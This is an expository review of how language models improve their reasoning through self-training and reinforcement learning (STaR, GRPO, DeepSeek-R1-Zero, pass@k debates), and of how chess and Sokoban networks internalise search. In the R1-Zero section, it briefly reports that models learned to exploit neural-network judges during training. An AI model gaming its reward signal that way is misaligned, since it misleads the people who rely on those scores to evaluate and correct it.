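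Writing the reasoning with the answer in view probably explains only part of this drop. The training questions came from a general chat site and included little comparable mathematics, and there was no AIME result for a model trained on ordinary reasoning for the same questions. A smaller test on open-ended questions did include that comparison, and the models scored almost the same, 45.2 when trained on ordinary reasoning and 44.0 when trained on reasoning written with the answer in view.

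In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the correct answers to guide a small model toward more solutions, then trained it on the results. They found neither much harm nor much benefit. Compared with ReST-EM, the model's accuracy was the same on medical exam questions, at 41.6%, and slightly lower on GSM8K.

Using the correct answer to repair failed attempts worked better. Zhong and colleagues looked for places where the model had stated the right answer before changing it, cut the reasoning off there and had the model answer immediately. Adding these repaired attempts raised accuracy on the medical questions to 44.5%. The model had written the reasoning in them without seeing the correct answer.

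### What repeated rounds damage

More rounds don't reliably help on harder tasks. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments with a 1.5-billion-weight model, the first round of STaR lowered accuracy on the medical questions from 38.1% to 36.0%, and after three rounds it was only 38.5%. A 3-billion-weight model fell from 49.0% to 47.8% after three rounds of STaR. With ReST-EM, the smaller model improved in every round and reached 45.5%.

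Zhong and colleagues identify two reasons why such loops fall short on hard tasks. The first is that easy questions supply most of the training data. Even a larger model with ten attempts per question found no correct solution to more than 500 of about 8,300 questions. The second is repetitive reasoning. When the researchers trained the model on the most repetitive correct solutions, it wrote longer answers and answered fewer questions correctly.

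Repeated training can also damage skills outside the training task. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a related method that compares correct solutions with incorrect ones and starts each round from the previous round's weights. The model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 52.6% after the first round to 41.3% after the third. With their own filtering and repaired attempts, accuracy stayed near 53.5%, so carrying the weights forward doesn't by itself cause the loss.

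Flawed reasoning that passes the filter can also build up. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) ran five rounds of training on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter model. One version of the loop kept every solution with a correct answer. Another also recalculated the arithmetic and checked for contradictory or impossible values, such as a negative number of people. About 34% of the solutions with correct answers failed these extra checks.

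| What the loop kept | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random solution per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Solutions with correct answers | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Solutions that also passed the step checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The version with stricter checks started slightly behind but was still improving when the others had stalled or declined. Its solutions also stayed more varied. The 34% figure is only a rough measure of bad reasoning, because the checks rely on simple text matching. They can miss errors written in words and flag a sound solution that reuses a variable's name, though Zhang's manual audit found few wrongful rejections. The experiment also covers only one model and fairly easy problems.

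Another possible casualty is *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that loops like STaR damage this match because the model trains only on successes and never sees what a failure looks like. They measure confidence by asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then sort the answers into groups B by confidence and calculate

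error = Σ (|B|/N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|,

where N is the total number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and 60% of them are right, the error is 0.3.

Their own method, EpiCaR, trains the model on its correct solutions and also on judging all its attempts, with "yes" as the target for correct ones and "no" for the rest. The calibration errors on MATH were:

| Model | Before training | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
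|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

These results support the argument only weakly. STaR greatly increased the error of one model out of six, Qwen-3-4B, and the same model's error on GSM8K fell from 0.364 to 0.099. Training could have produced both results simply by making the model more confident. The model was right on 85% of the GSM8K problems before training, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of its error there, and the rest must have come from too little confidence. More confidence would help on GSM8K and hurt on MATH, where the model was right less than half the time. Compared with STaR, EpiCaR reduced the error for the three larger models in the table and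 for Llama-3-3B, but increased it for the two smallest.

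## Reinforcement learning on sampled reasoning, and whether it adds anything new

STaR and ReST-EM train only on correct answers and improve a model in a few large rounds. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes thousands of small steps and also makes wrong answers less likely. In 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that became good at competition mathematics this way without first training on worked solutions. Researchers have since disputed whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

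### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained only to predict text. Developers usually train such a model on human-written examples before applying reinforcement learning. The team skipped that step because they suspected human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

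For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers. The team used a short prompt to request the reasoning between one pair of tags, followed by the result between another. Fixed rules scored each answer, giving equal weight to a correct result and to use of the tags. The scoring compared mathematical results with known answers and ran code on test cases. The team did not use a neural network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

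The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

The answers also became steadily longer, although neither reward depended on length. The model began using hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) to check its steps and try alternatives, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" suddenly rose. When the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, both answer length and accuracy jumped.

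R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, the team built DeepSeek-R1, which first learned from a few thousand readable examples. After training on these examples alone, it scored 59.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%, and the remaining stages brought it to 79.8%, only slightly above R1-Zero.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) acknowledges, however, that the base model's training text contained a lot of written-out reasoning, including web pages with many answers by OpenAI's models. It says that this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning then identified and strengthened the good ones.

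### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the answers earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆, answer i gets the *advantage*

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose one answer is right and 15 are wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

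| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalize |

A right answer therefore counts for more when it is rare.

The full objective, which training tries to make large, is the average over the group of

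min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β · KL.

The ratio ρ_i compares the answer's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, making a right answer more than 20% more likely doesn't increase the objective any further. The KL term penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model. For R1-Zero, β was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it began over the whole run.

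If all 16 answers are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model can still learn to use the right format from the tag reward, but it learns nothing about the problem from the group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all 16 answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 19% at a success rate of one in ten, 85% at one in a hundred and 98% at one in a thousand.

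R1-Zero's training went through its questions about 1.6 times, so a typical question got 16 or 32 attempts. If the model's success rate on a question is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one right answer to it during the whole run is 2–3%, unless practice on other problems raises the rate first. Hinton and Nowlan gave their organisms up to 1,000 trials at a single problem. GRPO makes far fewer attempts at each problem and relies on the shared weights for practice on one problem to help with others.

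### Pass@k and the crossing curves

To find out whether a trained model can solve anything that its base model couldn't, researchers let both try many times and compare their pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.01), a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256) is about 92%. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n include a correct one. This is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. They average the result over all problems in a test.

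Training can raise this average at k = 1 and lower it at k = 256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many real models. In mathematics, they compared LLaMA-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained with RLVR. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. The RLVR-trained models led at k = 1, but the models without RLVR caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9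 points at k = 128.

On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same problems, and the choice made little difference. Each trained model's pass@1 was 42 to 44 points below the base model's pass@256. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and that its reasoning ability remains bounded by the base model's.

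Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. The samples are small, but they are consistent with the programming results, where a guess would have to pass a set of software tests.

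Wen and colleagues reached a more favorable view of RLVR in 2025. They found, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning when the measure covers both the reasoning and the answer. This fits the earlier result from Mang and colleagues, whose model found a larger number of sound solutions after training that graded its reasoning. Both results suggest that the supposed ceiling depends partly on what the verifier checks in training and testing.

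Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is harder to assess. They measured the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's answers and found it typical of the base model's own more likely answers, but they tested only two AIME problems. Also, a language model assigns some probability to every possible text, so "contains" can only mean that the base model produces a solution within a realistic number of tries.

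### How training loses variety

Researchers measure variety with *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, and two options at 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06. Entropy usually falls during RLVR.

Part of the reason is that every correct method earns the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 10% of the time and by a rare one 0.5% of the time. In groups of 16 answers, the common method appears in 81% of groups and the rare one in 8%. Training reinforces the common method about 20 times as often, and some of the probability it gains comes from the rare one. Once the common method succeeds nearly every time, almost all groups are entirely correct and training on that problem stops, even if the model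 no longer uses the rare method.

Losing the rare method does no harm on that problem, but it does if the method was the only one that worked on some other problem, because the model uses the same weights for both.

Variety falls as reward rises. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to the same AIME problem from a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and counted how many different openings they had, comparing the first 300 characters. RLVR nearly doubled the model's accuracy and reduced the number of openings from 15.6 to 3.2. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0, and some of that drop reflects higher accuracy, since all correct answers are the same.

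Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the output probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy only partly explains the gap.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the base model solves rarely but not hopelessly, with a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%. In theory, training should help with these as well. If w is the probability of a correct answer, and training could use the exact expected reward while staying close to the original model, the new probability would be

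w′ = w·e^β / (w·e^β + 1 − w),

where β, unlike in the GRPO formula, sets how strongly the reward counts. With w = 0.01 and β = 5, it rises from 1% to 60%. Real training sees only a few samples. With eight answers per question, a group misses a 1% solution 92% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights and making the model more confident. The rare solution can become too unlikely to sample before training has ever reinforced it.

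Zhou tested this account with a modified version of GRPO. The base model first tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, normal training proceeds. If it fails every time, training keeps the model close to its original behavior on that problem. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO. The model trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving problems in the range Zhou had predicted, while the model trained with the modified version still solved them.

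Being selective seems to matter. When Yue and colleagues held their model close to a reference on all problems, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. But Zhou's method protects rare solutions mostly by seldom training on the problems where they occur. A problem with a 1% success rate fails the eight-try check 92% of the time, yet a loop of search and distillation has the most to gain on such problems. Finding these rare successes reliably takes hundreds of tries, as in the algebra example.

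### Making a rare success common

"New" can mean three things here. Training might make a rare success common, combine known steps into a solution the model had never produced as a whole, or reach a solution the model could not find by sampling at all. The evidence for the first is by far the best.

Zhang and colleagues measured pass@k on 120 AIME problems for their Qwen3 model. The last row of the table shows a hybrid described below.

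| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After RLVR | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

One attempt by the trained model succeeds about as often as four by the base model, and the ratio was nearly the same for a model twice the size. The trained model's advantage disappears at 256 attempts. By this measure, RLVR moved a search of about four tries into the weights, though the trained model also writes answers twice as long.

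The researchers then asked which of the trained model's choices produce the gain. They had the base model write each answer, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, but in the main run this recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Each substituted token also changes what the base model writes afterwards, so answers grew almost as long as the trained model's.

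The first borrowed token was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. Zhang and colleagues cite work that traces this opening to the model's earlier training data, so the word, somewhat like Waddington's heat shock, probably triggers a style of reasoning that the model had already learned.

The later tokens contributed more, and simple rules could not replace them. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" where the trained model often does, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. In some of the successful hybrid answers, a borrowed "Wait" came just before a check for double-counting, though about three quarters of the borrowed tokens in these answers only changed the wording. Training seems to teach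 the model when to check its work, as well as to check it more often.

RLVR also does more than make the model more confident in general. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model's own distribution raised to the fourth power, which turns odds of 60 to 40 into about 84 to 16. This favors answers the model already finds likely, whether or not they are correct. On MATH-500, which is easier than AIME, the method recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR in three pairs of models. On AIME, it did not consistently improve results, and more answers ended in repetition.

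The hybrid's results also weaken the idea that improving accuracy must reduce variety. At 256 attempts, it solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar but could be due to chance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, in proportions set to match the hybrid's pass@1, reached only 61.5%. Zhang and colleagues caution that the hybrid needs both models at every step, and that its results don't establish that RLVR creates reasoning the base model lacked.

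*Neural Thickets* gives another reason to think that much of the gain was easy to reach from the pretrained model. Its method makes thousands of copies of a pretrained model, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and scores them on training problems. The best 50 copies then vote on the answer to each new problem. With equal computing power for training, this mostly matched or beat GRPO on models of up to 8 billion weights. The method uses variation and selection but no write-back, since nothing from the solved problems enters the weights. It worked because useful changes were common near the pretrained weights, and more so in larger models.

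The comparison makes random search look slightly better than it is. Using 50 votes takes 50 times as much compute per answer, and some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Most of the changes that helped with one kind of task also hurt performance on others.

### Combining known steps into a new solution

A model may be able to produce each step of a solution and still never produce the whole. Suppose a proof needs ten difficult steps, and the model finds each with a probability of 1%. If it has to start over after every miss, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, as with the ten-move attack on a Go program. If practice on easier problems raises each probability to 50%, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for a loop to start reinforcing the solution. Pass@256 on the base model would not have shown that this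 was possible.

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* proves a result of this kind for a simplified model of reasoning, in which each state is a statement and each move between states is a reasoning step. The states form K clusters of about M each. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect states within a cluster. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead to another cluster and have a small probability of order ε. The reasoner has to find a path from a starting statement to a target many clusters away.

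The expected number of steps is roughly

K · M / ε,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The reasoner spends most of its time wandering within a cluster before it happens on a way out, and it has to do this about K times. The time grows in proportion to K because the reasoner continues from wherever it has arrived. In the example above, a model that could keep its progress would need about 100 tries for each of the ten steps, or 1,000 in total, instead of 10²⁰ fresh attempts. This suggests one reason why longer answers, with room to check and try again, helped R1-Zero so much.

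The search in this model looks for the hard steps themselves:

1. It picks a random state and starts several random walks from there.
2. It records the states that the walks visit in the early stage, which shows the extent of the cluster.
3. It lets the walks continue until they leave the cluster, and marks each exit as a hard step.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the marked steps more likely.

After enough repetitions, the search finds nearly all the hard steps. Training can then raise their probability from ε to a much larger value, up to a limit that depends on cluster size, while hardly changing the rest of the model's behavior. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in 50,000, the expected time falls by a factor of 20. The whole search takes about as long as solving one problem without it, so the time saved soon exceeds the time spent searching. A smaller model can also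 learn just the connections between clusters, and it then finds a route in time proportional to K, however rare the hard steps were at first.

Making every unlikely step more likely doesn't help, since many unlikely steps lead nowhere important. The reasoner has to explore widely to identify which steps connect clusters. The paper proves that, in a version of the task where each hard step also changes a hidden value that the reasoner must calculate, a learner with access only to the neighborhood of one generated path needs a number of training queries that grows exponentially with K.

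The theorem supports the claim about combination better than any broader one. In this model, the reasoner has already learned every possible step and its correct probability in pretraining, and reinforcement learning only changes how often it takes each step. Any new path is therefore a combination of steps it already knew. The reward also goes directly to hard steps, whereas RLVR rewards everything in an answer that ends correctly, including steps that contributed nothing.

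The pass@k experiments don't establish how often real models make such combinations, because AIME and MATH problems don't come with a record of which steps a model already knows. A model that solves a problem only after training may have combined familiar steps, or it may have been able to solve the problem before training with a few hundred more tries.

### Reaching what the model never sampled

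Cai and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. The model might still solve the problem with more tries, so a claim that training has reached something new is always relative to the number of tries.

If a model never samples a correct answer to a problem, GRPO gets no direct signal from that problem. Any progress on it has to come from training on other problems or from an outside source. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the set of problems a model can solve, which would be progress through training on other problems. Longer training alone doesn't guarantee this, since pass@256 kept falling as training went on in Yue and colleagues' run.

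Outside help can clearly expand the range of problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. The search had taken place in DeepSeek-R1, and distillation gave the smaller model solutions it would not have found itself.

Cai and colleagues tried to achieve this with very little help. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and repeated three stages three times:

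1. The model tries each training problem up to 256 times. This separates problems it solves easily from those it solves only after dozens of attempts and those it never solves.
2. The model trains on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it can solve.
3. GRPO continues on a range of problems that is difficult but still produces some successes.

The third stage depends on how often a group of G answers contains both successes and failures, which has probability

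1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

The chance of a useful group is highest when the model succeeds half the time. When the success rate p is very low, this chance is about G·p, so raising p from one in 10,000 to one in 100 makes a useful group nearly 100 times as likely. A few good examples could therefore have a large effect by producing more groups that reinforcement learning can learn from.

On average over three mathematics tests, ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by −0.5 points from the base models, and the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. The average for ordinary RLVR conceals large differences:

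| Model | Test | Base pass@256 | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

Ordinary RLVR, without a teacher, raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests. Narrowing is therefore a frequent but not inevitable result of RLVR.

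These gains call for caution, partly because the starting scores are low. Qwen3-8B got 20% of MATH-500 problems right on the first try, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model. Differences in prompts, length limits or model versions could explain the gap, but a model that scores so far below its ability can improve without learning any new mathematics. The teacher's instructions also required every solution to end with a clearly marked final answer, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer properly. Cai and colleagues compared the curriculum with the base models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with training on the teacher's examples alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the reinforcement learning that followed.

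AlphaGo Zero started from random play, yet it needed no teacher. Yue and colleagues suggest that language offers too many possibilities for current methods to explore well. A Go program chooses among at most a few hundred legal moves, and noise helps it try moves it would otherwise neglect, whereas RLVR samples what the model already tends to write.

Self-play in Go also provides a success to learn from in every finished game, because one side wins however badly both play. The opponent improves along with the player, so the games stay at a suitable level. If a mathematics problem in a fixed set is too hard, the model has to improve on others first, and someone has to supply those others at the right level.

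## How much of the search moves into the weights

A network that has learned from a search may later do well without it. It may have memorized good moves for positions like those it has seen, learned a shorter procedure that usually gives the same answer, or learned to run a search of its own inside its layers. Removing the original search doesn't show which of these happened, because the network would still do well in every case. Researchers therefore also test it on unfamiliar problems, give it extra time, and alter its internal activity to find out what its choices depend on.

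### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much of a chess engine's skill a single round of distillation can put into a network. The engine, Stockfish 16, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, estimating the chance of winning after that move. Transformers with up to 270 million weights then learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Stockfish never used the network, so it did not improve as the network learned, unlike the search in AlphaGo Zero's loop.

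The researchers compared the largest transformer with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method:

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy output only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
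| Leela, policy output only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

In fast online games against people, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Recall alone can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a new position, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But the transformer is still weaker than Stockfish, which it was trained to imitate. Stockfish's rating is 412 points higher, so it would score about 91% in a match between them.

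Part of what search adds was already in the weights. A player that uses only the value output has to evaluate the position after each legal move, which amounts to looking one move ahead. AlphaZero plays 215 points better this way than with its policy output alone, and Leela 126 points better. Full search adds more than 400 further points for each.

The transformer learned the value of each move but not the line of play behind it. Ruoss and colleagues counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network could switch between several winning plans without finishing any of them. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them, so the player still relied on search in those positions.

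They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights constant. Networks with 8, 16 or 32 layers solved about 80% of puzzles, compared with 55% for two layers and 41% for four. Layers run one after another, so deeper networks may do better because they can calculate in several steps. However, the drop from two layers to four doesn't fit that explanation, and the experiment didn't include any examination of the networks' internal computations.

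### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a version of Leela's policy network that had learned to imitate tree searches run by an earlier model. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate internal activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study which squares matter to its choice of move.

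The study used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player then makes the third move of the sequence, which completes or continues the combination. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the third.

Three experiments support this:

- **Swapping activity.** The researchers changed a detail of the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activity for one square at one layer from the altered board into a run on the original. Swapping the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average at layer 10. That is a fall from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the remaining squares, apart from the altered square and the first move's destination,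 averaged 0.55.
- **Cutting a connection.** Leela's attention heads pass information between squares. In one of them, the researchers set to zero the single number that controls the flow from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds by over 1.5, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers in that head together did much less.
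- **Reading out the move.** A simple classifier predicted the third move's destination from Leela's internal activity with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, it managed 15%.

These results are hard to explain if Leela only recalls a first move for each type of position. But they don't establish that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares alternatives. The researchers also chose difficult puzzles that Leela gets right, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not capture the piece that had just moved.

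A follow-up by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined, among other things, whether Leela compares alternative lines. In 609 puzzles, Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as expected if it compares both lines. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh.

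The same attention head handled similar patterns of moves whether they came early or late in a line, which suggests a reusable procedure. But different heads mattered for checkmates and for other combinations, and some patterns produced hardly any effect. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) raise a different challenge in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer, and found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead remained in these "forgotten" puzzles. A classifier could read out the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and Leela's value output favored the right move in 97% of cases.

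About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety overrides the calculation. They shifted the activity at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats counted for less, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift added 519 solutions and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found.

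The final layer helps much more than it hurts overall, raising the policy's tournament rating from 1,670 to 2,268. The training method didn't favor the safe moves, since Leela's training search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move when the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles. These positions had probably never come up in training, so a preference that works in ordinary games carried over to them uncorrected, much as KataGo's misjudgment of rings did. A network that fails without search may therefore still have weights capable of finding the answer.

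### Planning without a search to copy

A network can also develop something like search without being trained to imitate a search. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no tree search and no built-in model of the game. The network carries its internal activity from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move.

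Bush and colleagues could read from the network's activity at each square whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed a plan, which seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before starting, the plan came to match its later moves more closely.

They then edited the plan and found that it guides what the network does. In levels built with a short and a long route, they added activity marking the short route as unused and the long one as the way to go. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size worked in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% of cases, respectively.

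A network can have a plan without searching for one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define search as producing several full or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. In a similar network, they found no stored value for each plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones where a standard search algorithm examines more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search explicitly.

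*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the network's weights, complicates that conclusion. It identified parts of the network that each represent moving in one direction from a given square. Learned connections extend a path one square at a time from boxes and targets. If the path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route emerge. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other. Cutting the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

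The network produces competing partial plans and selects among them, but not by adding up the reward of each. A shorter route tends to win because its two ends meet first. The network may be best described as using a shorter procedure, specialized for Sokoban, that achieves much of what a search would. After the researchers strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, a network trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level, which memorized solutions could hardly explain.

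### Removing the reasoning text

Language models can carry out intermediate steps in writing, so researchers can take the steps away and see what is left. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did this gradually with multiplication. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights, to write out long multiplication. For 12 × 34 it writes 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number in reverse order. They then deleted the working from the training examples, a few tokens at a time from the beginning. With s tokens gone from working z₁ to z_m, the loss for problem x and answer y is

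L = −log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).

So the model has to produce the rest of the working without having written the beginning. Eventually no working is left, and the model gives the answer directly.

| Digits in each number | Working written out | Trained on answers only | Working removed in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

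For nine-digit numbers, the written steps had taken 246 tokens, and removing them made the model 11 times faster. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a network to predict the internal activity of another network that wrote out its steps. With GPT-2 Small, it reached 97% accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones.

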